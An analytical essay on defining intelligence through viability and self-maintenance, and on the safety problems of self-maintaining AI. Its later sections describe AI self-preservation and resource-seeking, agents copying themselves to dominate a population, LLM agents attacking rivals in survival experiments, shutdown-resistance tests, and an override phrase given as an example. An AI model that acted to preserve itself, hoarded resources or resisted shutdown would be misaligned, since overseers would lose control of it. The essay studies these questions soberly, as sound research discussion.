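Suppose a robot uses one unit of energy at every step, whether it moves or waits. When it runs out, it stops permanently. A charger refills it to 10 units as soon as it arrives. If the robot is $d$ steps from the charger, reaching it takes $d$ units, and the robot must arrive with at least one left, so it is viable only if it has at least $d+1$ units. The table shows the case where the robot is three steps away.

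| Energy left | Still running | Viable | What the robot can afford to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Move one step further away, then return |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Wait for one step, then return |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Go straight to the charger |
| 3 | Yes | No | Nothing that will save it |

With three units left, the robot still works perfectly but cannot avoid stopping. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives this as the reason a controller cannot simply avoid failure one step at a time.

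In more complicated cases, engineers can find the kernel by trimming, which *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes. For the charger robot, they would start with every state in which it is still running. They would first remove the states from which every action leads to a stop, namely those with one unit left anywhere except at the charger. They would then remove the states from which every action leads to a state already removed, such as those with two units left two or more steps from the charger. They would repeat this until a round removes nothing, and the remaining states are the kernel.

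This suggests a way to close the gap Di Paolo found. Ashby's limits could be warning lines inside the lethal limits. An animal that is too hot has crossed a warning line, but it is still viable if it can reach shade in time.

A system inside its viability kernel can stay viable, but it won't necessarily do so. A robot with four units of charge left, three steps from its charger, will still run out if it turns the wrong way. On a viability-based definition, intelligence is what keeps a system inside its kernel when that is difficult, for instance because someone has moved the charger. But a robot that never leaves its charger will stay viable forever with no intelligence, so viability alone cannot be the measure of intelligence.

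### Systems that produce themselves

In the charger example, an engineer decides what counts as failure. Some biologists and philosophers think that a living thing sets this standard itself, because of the way it is organised. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually regenerates itself and separates itself from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, which holds together the chemicals those reactions need. A crystal is not autopoietic, because once formed it lasts without having to remake itself.

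*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces values to this kind of organisation. Unlike a ball, which goes wherever someone pushes it, a living system needs a constant supply of energy and materials. Its survival is precarious, so some things are good for it and others are bad.

Enactivism, a school of cognitive science that builds on this work, holds that minds grow out of the same self-maintenance. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) used this idea to explain what they thought robots lacked. A robot with a body can sense and steer around obstacles, but the obstacles matter only to its designer. Froese and Ziemke argued that obstacles could matter to the robot itself only if the robot met two requirements.

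The first is constitutive autonomy, which means that the system generates and sustains its own identity under precarious conditions. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) explains that each process in such a system supports at least one other process and would break down without support from at least one other.

The other requirement is adaptivity, which means that the system must regulate its own states and its dealings with the environment to avoid situations that would end its viability. Di Paolo's definition, which Kiverstein and colleagues quote, requires a system near the edge of viability to distinguish changes that bring it closer to the edge from changes that take it away, and to turn the first kind into the second. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison does this. Self-production alone would divide situations only into those that destroy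 the system and those that don't, whereas adaptivity allows them to be better or worse for the system while it is still alive.

Robots that make their own parts are hard to build, so some researchers look instead for self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, which work rather like habits. Di Paolo's slides describe a simple robot that he evolved to approach a light. Its artificial neurons could change their connections only when their activity was too high or too low. When he swapped its left and right sensors, the robot lost its internal stability, and its connections changed until it eventually approached the light again. It had never encountered swapped sensors during its evolution, which selected only for approaching the light normally and for keeping neural activity steady. The robot's design builds on the homeostat, and like the homeostat, the robot would have come to no harm if it had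 failed.

### What active inference adds

Active inference is an attempt to describe self-maintenance mathematically. It comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which living things keep themselves in the states they expect to be in by acting to minimise free energy, roughly a measure of how badly a system's expectations fit what it senses. If the charger robot expects its battery to be at least half full but the gauge reads 20%, it could reduce the mismatch by deciding that the gauge is broken or by recharging to make its expectation true. In active inference, a system chooses actions that minimise free energy over time.

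The viability kernel separates safe states from doomed ones, but it does not specify what a system with incomplete information should do next. Active inference offers a single quantity, free energy, that can guide both what the system believes and what it does. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics also fits systems that nobody would consider agents. Two pendulums that fall into step behave as if each were inferring the other's motion, but neither can act to change its situation. They call this "mere" active inference. In adaptive active inference, a system chooses actions based on the free energy it expects in the future. They cite a simulated bacterium that learned in this way to follow chemical gradients.

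Many enactivists reject the free energy principle as a theory of life. They object that its mathematics describes a system that keeps returning to the same steady pattern and retains no trace of its history, whereas living things can change form, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly. Some also argue that its assumptions hold only if the system and its environment influence each other symmetrically, which would leave out the active regulation that makes something an agent. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system could move among several patterns without settling into any of them, and so retain its history, but they knew of no one who had built such a model.

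López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) raise a more basic problem in *A Matter of Time*. Active inference separates a system from its environment by a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket, but drawing this boundary around a cell does not explain what makes or repairs the cell's membrane. They accept active inference as a way to describe a system only after someone has established that the system maintains itself.

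### How agents and goals arise

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, think that definitions based on goals start too late. Legg and Hutter's definition begins with an agent that already has a boundary, some abilities and a goal, all of which real agents have to develop. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that general intelligence begins with forming or identifying problems, well before anyone solves them. Giving an agent every possible goal at once would not help, because whatever it did for some goals would work against others. Having a goal means having a particular point of view, which may take shape gradually.

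They therefore define intelligence as the process through which agents form, along with their goals and the distinctions they make, and call this open-ended intelligence. Their view suits open-ended systems, which keep producing new behaviours or goals rather than working towards one fixed target. It has much in common with enactivism but does not make survival the test. When two companies merge, for example, a new agent forms and neither of the old ones survives.

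Legg and Hutter could answer that they wanted to measure agents, not to explain where agents come from, and that a measure is no worse for leaving this out. Weinbaum and Veitas also overstate their case when they claim that Legg and Hutter's definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. The definition covers every environment that a program could describe, including many with other agents in them. Weinbaum and Veitas's own definition does badly on Carnap's criterion of exactness, since they describe open-ended intelligence as a concept that "can never be spoken of clearly".

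### Having something at stake

Several papers from 2026 try to make the viability-based view more exact. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) explains why a thermostat does not qualify. A thermostat can fail to keep a room at the chosen temperature, but it still works in a cold room, and its owner can change the chosen temperature without impairing it. The condition it maintains is merely stipulated. A system has something at stake only if the condition it maintains is constitutive, meaning that the system's own operation depends on maintaining it.

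By this test, the charger robot has something at stake, because it stops when its energy runs out. Page does not require a system to produce its own parts. Enactivists who do require this can point to a difference between the robot and a cell. Once out of energy, the robot would sit undamaged until someone plugged it in. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) points out that an organism's structure begins to decay as soon as its metabolism stops.

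Page proposes that every adaptive system must perform six basic computations: matching its effort to demand, selecting what deserves attention, telling good from bad, locating itself, distinguishing itself from its surroundings, and adjusting with experience. He suggests that familiar AI failures occur because these computations are missing. For instance, a model that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page has failed to distinguish its own instructions from outside material. Page concedes that these failures also have ordinary engineering explanations and that matching them to his list proves nothing. He considers it a better test to check whether each computation can fail while the other five continue.

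López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four properties that people often confuse. A system has autonomy if it regenerates the structures that keep it going. It is goal-directed if its behaviour favours states in which it remains viable. It has agency if it also acts in anticipation of possible futures, using an internal organisation that it maintains itself. It is open-ended if it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as viable for it. A flame has none of these properties, because it does not produce or repair what sustains it.

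They also adapt Chollet's measure of learning efficiency so that it takes viability into account:

$$\text{VCSA}=\frac{\overline V\,\Delta K}{\epsilon+\sum_j \lambda_j\tilde C_j}$$

where:

- VCSA stands for viability-corrected skill acquisition;
- $\Delta K$ is the improvement in skill, and $\overline V$ is the system's average viability while it learns, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- $\tilde C_j$ is the cost in data, energy, development or time, relative to a chosen baseline, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight of that cost;
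- $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose two robots learn at the same total cost of 1. One improves by 0.4 but keeps running its battery low, so its average viability is 0.5 and it scores about 0.2. The other improves by only 0.3 but stays fully viable, so it scores about 0.3. However, the formula does not account for who keeps the system viable. If engineers look after a robot so well that its viability never drops, the correction does not change its score. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore want researchers to use the formula alongside other measures, including one of whether the system maintains itself.

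Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, is more concerned with what separates intelligence from the mere order found in crystals and hurricanes. He defines intelligence as the capacity, under limited resources, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. In his toy example, a system must choose the right action to stay viable. It sees one piece of information that determines that action and another that is irrelevant. He compares three ways of learning, then estimates how they would do across 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant detail.

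| What the system learns | Information stored | Useful information | Accuracy in training | Success across environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The underlying rule | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 1.00 |
| Every case separately | 2 bits | 1 bit | 100% | 0.54 |
| Only the irrelevant detail | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 0.00 |

The first two systems look equally good in training, but the one that memorised every case often fails elsewhere. The final column shows what Djordjevic calls adaptive reach, the average probability of staying viable or achieving a goal over a range of environments. He acknowledges that the standard may be survival for an organism but a goal chosen by someone else for a machine. His definition can therefore leave out viability, in which case it becomes an objective-based definition that also considers resources.

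### Bacteria, language models and hard tasks

Bacteria have persisted for billions of years with very little intelligence, so length of survival is a poor measure of it. Supporters of this definition can instead measure the range of disturbances a system can handle, or how fast it learns while remaining viable. They can also treat viability as a requirement for intelligence that doesn't determine how much of it a system has. These replies meet the objection but give up part of the original claim, because the amount of intelligence now depends on breadth or learning speed, which other definitions already measure, and viability supplies only the standard of success.

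Living things do not always put their own survival first, either. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* assumes that organisms' values serve their evolutionary fitness, which includes reproduction. The individual salmon finds the way upstream, though one could say that it keeps its lineage viable rather than itself.

Language models pose a harder problem because they are highly capable but have nothing at stake. GPT-6 Astra excelled at the ARC-AGI-3 games, although losing would have had no consequences for it. One possible reply comes from *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), which argues on physical grounds that a system cannot stay highly intelligent for long if it erodes its own internal structure. This seems right, but something other than the system can preserve that structure, as engineers can for a language model by keeping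 backup copies.

A better reply is to narrow the claim. Froese and Ziemke wanted to model natural minds and explain how things could matter to a system from its own point of view. They acknowledged that the shortcomings they saw in robots might be irrelevant to engineers. On this reading, enactivists can accept that a language model solves difficult problems while denying that the solutions matter to it.

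Ma and Narayanan (2026) object in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". In their view, organisms need intelligence because staying alive in a changing world is hard, and a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could require it too. They add that an uncaring program that only does what people tell it could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. Enactivists can answer that survival is unlike other tasks because an organism that dies has no further goals, whereas a chess player who loses can play again. Even if this difference makes viability more than one objective among others, it would not show that other hard tasks cannot produce intelligence, and the success of language models suggests that they can.

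Much of the disagreement eases once life, agency and intelligence are treated as separate questions. Life concerns whether a system produces and maintains itself. Agency, in the demanding sense of López-Díaz and Gershenson, concerns whether it acts on its own behalf and takes the future into account. Intelligence concerns how well it learns, predicts or solves problems. A bacterium is alive but not very intelligent, while a language model may be intelligent without being alive. The viability-based view is most convincing as an account of life and agency. As a definition of intelligence, it excludes systems that most people would now call intelligent.

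### Whether current AI systems are viable agents

AI systems can keep running for a long time, but mostly because people and other machines keep them running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that memory, scheduled tasks and an institution's dependence on a service can all keep an AI process going even if it has no desire to preserve itself. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that agents built on language models still mostly depend on prompts, schedules and delegated tasks. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that current AI lacks any viability of its own, though they do not rule out artificial systems that would have it.

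*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* argues that the enormous energy consumption of data centres does not give a language model a metabolism. The equipment uses the energy, while the model is a pattern that the equipment happens to carry. A copy on a disconnected drive needs no energy to remain intact.

*Identity and Self as Physical Signatures of Life in Dictyostelium* (2026) argues that programming a model to protect itself would not give it a self, because the protection would only carry out someone else's intention. This argument is weaker than it seems, because animals did not choose their protective reflexes either, but got them through natural selection. A clearer difference is that an animal's reflexes protect the same body that builds and repairs the nerves producing them.

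The verdict on a particular system depends on how much a definition demands.

| System | Actively keeps itself or something else within limits | Stops working if it fails | Makes and repairs its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Language model in a data centre | No, its operators do this | Does not apply | No |
| Robot that finds its own charger | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI agent that has to pay for its own computing | Yes | Yes | No |
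| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ma and Narayanan imagine something close to the agent in the fourth row. Their language model earns money online by selling code and data processing, and a person helps it get past identity checks. But they assume that energy and computing power are practically free, which removes the need to stay viable. If these cost money and nobody else paid for them, the agent would have something at stake by Page's test. If its owner then offered to pay, it would no longer have anything at stake, although nothing inside the model would have changed. An enactivist could take this as a reason to insist on self-production, which does not depend on who pays.

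## The safety problems of systems that maintain themselves

An AI agent that had to pay for its own computing would have a reason to keep running, whatever its task. According to the instrumental convergence argument, a coffee-fetching robot would protect itself only because it must keep running to fetch the coffee, an objective its designers could change. In a system that exists by maintaining itself, self-preservation is part of how the system works, so designers could not remove it without making a different kind of machine.

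A system that maintains itself has needs that nobody assigned to it, so specifying the right objective seems less central to safety. It matters more whether people can live alongside the system and who gets the electricity, hardware and money that both could use. If there are many such systems, some will last and multiply while others disappear, and the survivors may not be the ones people would have chosen. People might also have moral obligations to a machine for which things can go well or badly.

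Some researchers expect a system with limited needs to be safer than one that maximises something, because its needs can be met. Others expect that nobody could fully control a system with its own goals.

### Needs that can be met

Man and Damasio (2019) argue in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of its own, self-preservation, as living things do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they want to build robots that can sense threats to their existence, and these robots would then have to develop feelings to guide them to safety.

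*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) connects homeostasis with safety. A machine that maximises paperclips always has a use for one more. A thirsty animal, by contrast, drinks until it has had enough, and drinking far more would harm it and defeat the need it was trying to meet. For things with no natural upper limit, such as money, Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend diminishing returns, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before and a system with several aims does best by balancing them.

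Having many needs may also prevent extreme behavior. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes animals as having many partly independent ways of judging a situation, none of which always dominates. For example, a hungry animal approaching food may hear a twig crack, and its fear then overrides its hunger. When a course of action looks ideal by one standard, the others usually weigh against it.

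### How much security is enough

A system that needs only a limited amount of something can still have reason to make unlimited efforts to secure its supply. The robot that finds its own charger can hold only 10 units of energy, but a second charger would help if the first one broke, and spare parts, a private generator and a lock on the door would also make its supply more secure.

Suppose that a system has the same chance *p* of staying within its limits at every step, independently of earlier steps, and that leaving them once is fatal. Its chance of surviving *n* steps is then $p^n$.

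| Chance of staying within limits at each step | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | Practically 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | Practically 0 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

A system with a 99% chance of surviving each step will almost certainly fail within 1,000 steps. If it only has to last that long, extra security eventually adds little. Raising the chance per step from 99.999% to 99.9999% improves its overall chance of survival by less than one percentage point. Over a million steps, the same improvement raises its overall chance from almost nothing to more than a third. A system that aims to persist with no time limit can therefore always gain from more security, even if it never needs more than a fixed amount of energy. It might try to reduce the risk from people,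 because they can cut off its power.

One reply is that pursuing security leaves less time and fewer resources for other needs. A second charger needs maintenance, and a robot that guards its chargers all day will neglect everything else. But a system with plenty of resources, where a limit matters most, can meet all its other needs and still put the surplus into security. Designers could instead have the robot plan only a week ahead, accept a 99% chance of getting through that week, or treat effort on security as another quantity with an upper limit. These limits might work, but the designers would have to add them, because they don't follow from the goal of self-maintenance.

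### Language models with a level to maintain

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models stay within limits that someone else sets. In their simplest test of homeostasis, a model has to keep a number near a target for 100 steps. At each step it chooses how much to consume, which raises the number, and then the number changes randomly by between −5 and +3. Since the random change averages −1, consuming about one unit per step keeps the number steady.

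The model receives one point for each unit it consumes. Once the number it must maintain is more than 10 away from the target, the model also loses ten points per step for every unit of distance. A model that is 11 units over therefore loses 110 points at each step, far more than it could have gained by consuming the extra units, so it can't exploit the scoring by overconsuming. In a harder version, the model must maintain two independent numbers.

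Another test examines how a model uses a resource that regrows, a problem common to self-maintaining systems. The stock can hold 20 units. A model that takes five units per step lets the stock refill completely each time and collects 500 units in 100 steps. If it takes all 20 at once, only one unit grows back per step, and it ends up with 119.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each test ten times with Claude 3.5 Haiku and ten times with GPT-4o mini, then read the records to classify the failures. Some runs succeeded throughout. In many others, the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then began to consume more and more, or maintained one number and ignored the other. This happened even though the model had the full history and plenty of room in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The models could wait and do nothing when they had one number to maintain, but not when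 they had two. With the regrowing resource, GPT-4o mini instead failed by letting the stock fill up and then taking too little, often in pointless cycles.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to those of a runaway optimiser, but also suspect that the models were copying their own earlier moves. A model that has raised its consumption three times in a row may raise it again because that continues the pattern. Both models were small and dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The numbers also had no bearing on the models' own survival, so the tests don't show how a system with real needs would behave. They do show that describing a limited need to a model is not enough to limit its behaviour.

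### Efficiency and self-preservation

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* arrives at self-preservation from physics. Its measure of intelligence is an efficiency:

$$\chi_T=\frac{W_{\text{causal},T}}{I_{\text{irr},T}}$$

where:

- $\chi_T$ (chi) is the system's intelligence over a period $T$;
- $W_{\text{causal},T}$ is the physical work that the system brings about in its surroundings, leaving out whatever would have happened anyway;
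- $I_{\text{irr},T}$ is the information that the system processes irreversibly, for example by erasing it, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The formula includes irreversible processing because such processing unavoidably produces heat. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases a bit, merging two distinguishable states into one, must give off at least a minimum amount of heat. One simulation in the paper compares two devices that identify a signal's frequency. One is a set of oscillators that synchronize with matching signals, and the other is a digital counter that resets repeatedly. Each reset of a 10-bit counter erases about 6.9 nats of information. Both devices identified every signal correctly, but the oscillators scored about a thousand times higher. Legg and Hutter's example of the small-brained rat counts against this measure, which divides achievement by the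 resources used.

The argument for self-preservation follows from the measure's denominator, the amount of information a system processes irreversibly. Suppose two systems each do 1,000 units of work. The first keeps its memory in good order and processes 100 nats irreversibly, so it scores 10. The second loses 100 bits it needs and has to rebuild them, which adds about 69 nats and lowers its score to 5.9. A system that damages its own structure therefore scores as less intelligent, even if no one programmed it to value survival.

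This establishes that self-preservation is efficient, but systems do not always do what is efficient. The paper's conclusion that intelligent systems will tend to preserve themselves therefore relies on a conjecture that they tend towards higher throughput, meaning they use more energy and material. If the conjecture is right, self-maintaining systems are less likely to stop acquiring energy and material once they have enough.

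A ratio also places no limit on scale. A system that does 10 units of work per nat scores 10 whether it runs one workshop or a continent's industry. The paper notes this and proposes separate ceilings on how fast a system does work and processes information, along with a reserve for repairing errors. It presents the ceilings as conditions for stability but does not say how to enforce them. It describes systems that wear themselves out as self-limiting, and a highly intelligent system that preserves itself indefinitely as the harder case.

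For that case it recommends symbiosis. Two systems are symbiotic if each does at least as much work per unit of preserved information as it would alone, and at least one does more. Gut bacteria and their hosts are the model. But a person could be in a symbiotic relationship by this definition and still be worse off, for instance if an AI system helped them produce twice as much but they lost any say over what to produce. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) includes human welfare in the standard. It examines whether language models can have a preference for outcomes that are good for people, for the living world and for the AI system's own continued capability. Such a preference is most useful when some outcome is good for all three. If a drought forces a choice between cooling a data centre and watering crops, someone still has to decide whose needs come first.

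### Agents with ends of their own

*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) defines intelligence biologically, as the ability to survive. Bruiger argues that a chess program's intelligence belongs to the people who made it, because winning makes no difference to the program. On his account, a machine could have intelligence of its own only if it maintained itself, and it would then have its own goals, which might conflict with ours. He sees a paradox in people's wish to extend their control by automating everything, because full automation would require machines that act for themselves, and those machines would escape control. He compares them to human slaves, who wanted to live however devoted they seemed to their masters.

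He advises building tools instead. A self-driving car only has to crash rarely enough. It does not need to care whether it crashes, and engineers can reduce its errors one at a time. Giving it a stake in its own survival could make it less reliable, since it would have another reason to disobey. He accepts that artificial companions might live peacefully with people, but thinks human history gives little reason to count on it.

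In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) doubts that tools will be enough. He defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf in almost any situation, even a very unfamiliar one. A robot attendant in a nursing home would need autonomy, imagination and lifelong learning to avoid constantly asking for instructions. But the imagination that lets it work around a broken lift also lets it think of ways around a rule, and years of learning could erode the good behaviour it started with. Minai concludes that perfect alignment, meaning complete agreement with human values, is impossible for such an agent even in principle.

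He proposes bounded alignment as a realistic goal. An agent meets this standard if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily ideal, to almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it. People already expect this of well-behaved humans and trained animals. The name echoes Simon's bounded rationality.

The standard may be too lenient for machines that people can copy. If an attendant makes 1,000 decisions a day and 99.9% of them are acceptable, it makes one unacceptable decision a day. Ten thousand copies would make 10,000 a day, and because they share a design, many could make the same mistake at once, whereas human attendants would tend to make different mistakes.

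Minai also moves quickly from what an agent could do to what people should expect it to do. Locksmiths can open other people's doors, but most don't burgle houses. Minai expects worse of a general agent because he thinks it needs drives rooted in self-preservation, which lead to others, such as a drive for dominance. The success of language models suggests that a system can have broad abilities without such drives. Minai could answer that these models do nothing until someone gives them a task, and that an agent left to run a household for years would be different.

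### Selection among many systems

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a reason to think that self-maintaining systems would be dangerous. Natural selection favours organisms that get resources and keep rivals from getting them, which is why so many animals fight for rank. Language models, by contrast, are kept when people find them useful, and this selects for a willingness to please. That willingness causes harm when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, but it gives the model no motive to dominate anyone. The paper therefore considers today's models safe from this danger because they do not maintain themselves, whereas machines that had to compete for their own survival would lose this protection.

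Selection can let agents that copy themselves faster dominate a population, even if none of them plans a takeover. Suppose one in every 100 self-funding agents spends a little more of its earnings on running copies of itself, and this variant grows 5% faster per round than the others. It will make up 57% of the population after 100 rounds and more than 99% after 200. The result changes if people decide which agents get copied, because usefulness can then matter more than the ability to spread. The outcome therefore depends largely on who controls the copying and whether people can tell a useful agent from one that has merely made itself hard to replace.

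Some researchers would deliberately use a process like evolution. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses open-ended search, in which a program keeps generating new designs. In Tierra, an early example from the 1990s, small programs copied themselves in a shared computer memory. The first program was designed by hand, but evolution soon produced parasites that exploited other programs, and then parasites of the parasites.

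Ecoffet and colleagues explain the difficulty by separating what the researchers hope for, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents want. The researchers may hope for a helpful general intelligence while the search rewards only survival and copying, on the theory that intelligence will help with both. The agents may want something different from either. For example, evolution selected human ancestors for survival and reproduction, and they developed hunger and sexual desire as rough guides. In rich countries, more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation, and many use birth control.

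Ecoffet and colleagues argue that such gaps are not always bad. In their view, much of what people value, including justice and art, became possible because humans began to pursue more than survival and reproduction. Safety researchers usually try to keep an agent's aims close to the ones it was given, whereas open-ended search may produce its best results when agents develop other aims. But an agent that develops aims beyond copying itself won't necessarily come to care about people. Nobody knows how well developers could predict the outcome. Biologists still disagree about whether evolution would produce anything like human intelligence if it started over, and the evidence from isolated places such as Australia is mixed.

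### Language-model agents short of food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents in a simulated world, a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each agent used two units of energy to move or one to stay still, and gained 50 by reaching food. The researchers told the agents that they would die if their energy ran out, and that they could share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy, but did not tell them to survive. Where food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being asked to, and their numbers grew exponentially.

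In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. Killing the other could extend an agent's life by at most 20 steps. Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test after telling the agent, in one added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, but the route passed through poison that would soon kill it.

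| Model | Attacked, original instructions | Attacked, told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

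When the route was safe, every model except GPT-4o mini always obeyed. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's 83% may mean five attacks. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials under the original instructions.

Masumori and Ikegami describe the results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, and take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as a sign that it had treated the original situation as real. They also acknowledge that the behaviour might be sophisticated pattern matching, which fits the results better. A survival instinct should affect both kinds of test, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always walked into the poison, while GPT-4.1 mini never attacked and usually refused to cross. We would need a separate explanation for each model if we said that Gemini's instinct gives way to instructions.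 Refusing to cross is also ambiguous, because an agent that expects to die on the way might refuse only because it could not bring back the treasure.

Imitation explains the variety more easily. The models learned from text in which starving people sometimes fight and sometimes share, and a prompt about a game leads to different stories from a prompt about dying. The agent's energy was only a number in a prompt, and the model was unaffected when it reached zero. Tests in which models resist shutdown raise the same question of whether a model has a drive or is continuing a familiar story. The answer matters less to anyone the agent might harm, because an agent that controls real money or machinery could do the same damage by acting out a story about survival as by wanting to survive.

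Masumori and Ikegami also see an opportunity in agents that need resources. If society gave energy and support only to agents that behaved well, cooperation would become the best way to survive, and the agents would adjust as social norms changed. This might work while people control what the agents need, but it would also reward agents that merely appeared to cooperate. People would also have less influence over an agent as it built up reserves, and the survival figures above show why it would have reason to do so.

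### What people might owe a machine

If a machine has something at stake, people may have to consider its interests as well as its effects on them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* finds no such duty towards today's language models. It holds that feeling something means experiencing it as good or bad for one's own life, and that a prompt can neither help nor harm a language model in that way. A model may write that a conversation has upset it, but deleting the conversation removes every trace of the upset. The same reasoning would support a duty towards a machine that maintained a vulnerable body, though the paper doubts that anyone can yet build one as sensitive as an organism.

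Bruiger thinks a system could maintain itself and value things without being conscious, and few people would feel guilty about letting the charger robot run down. But he worries about how engineers would make more lifelike machines. Natural selection works by letting individuals die, so the equivalent for robots would mean destroying generation after generation of them, perhaps painfully.

The robots that Man and Damasio propose would raise most directly the question of whether switching off a machine can harm it, because they are meant to have feelings. An off switch would still protect people, but using it might also harm the robot, and the robot's fear of the switch could be part of what made it intelligent. Designers could avoid this conflict by building tools instead, as Bruiger advises. They would then give up any abilities that only a self-maintaining machine can have, though nobody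 has yet shown that such abilities exist.

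## Intelligence without goals, as understanding or as a list of capabilities

Bruiger's advice to build tools assumes that a machine can be very useful without goals of its own. Some researchers go further and define intelligence without reference to goals. Some of them define it as understanding, which means having knowledge and reasoning soundly from it, so the main safety task is to keep a highly intelligent system from becoming an agent. Others break human-level intelligence into a list of abilities and test each one, which makes the main task noticing when a system acquires a dangerous ability.

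### From tools to services

In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one but has no reason to trick her into taking it. His tool AI would calculate which action best served some purpose and display the result, whereas an agent would carry out the action. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern recounts this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

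Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the idea from single tools to an economy of them. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as a mind pursuing its own goals, a picture that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He looked instead at how people develop AI systems and what tasks those systems perform. On his account, a large collection of services, including services that develop new ones, could have general intelligence without any single system being good at everything. A hospital that needed software to read a new kind of scan, for example, could order it from a development service.

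Drexler treated agents as one class of product among many. A service could have a goal, as long as the goal was bounded. He gave translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. A good translator needs broad knowledge of the world, but its task is limited to translating the text. Drexler also used the orthogonality thesis to challenge the usual argument for instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that gives it little reason to seek power. He still expected many risks, including bad actors, addictive applications and the use of AI services to build dangerous agents.

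### How Scientist AI separates understanding from agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a single system that would be highly intelligent but have no goals. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge. They treat it as one of three properties that make a system an agent, along with affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They argue that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers of an uncontrolled agent, so they try to remove goal-directedness entirely and, as a precaution, keep affordances to a minimum.

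Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It should consider every plausible theory. Suppose two theories explain a river's behaviour equally well, but one gives a 90% chance of a flood and the other 10%. A system that settled on one theory would be overconfident, while Scientist AI should answer 50%. Its answers should also be calibrated, so that about half of the statements it rates at 50% turn out to be true.

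An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including text by people who lie or want power. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, explains how the Scientist AI design tries to avoid this. The training data would record most text only as something a particular source wrote, and the system would have to infer whether it was true. The system would treat the words "ignore all previous instructions" as evidence that someone had written them and would have no reason to obey them.

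Someone who defines intelligence by objectives could reply that accuracy is an objective too. For safety, it matters how training measures accuracy. If training rewarded a system when its published predictions came true, the system could do well by making them come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed dataset that its answers cannot change, and training would never reward it for the consequences of an answer. LawZero calls this consequence invariance.

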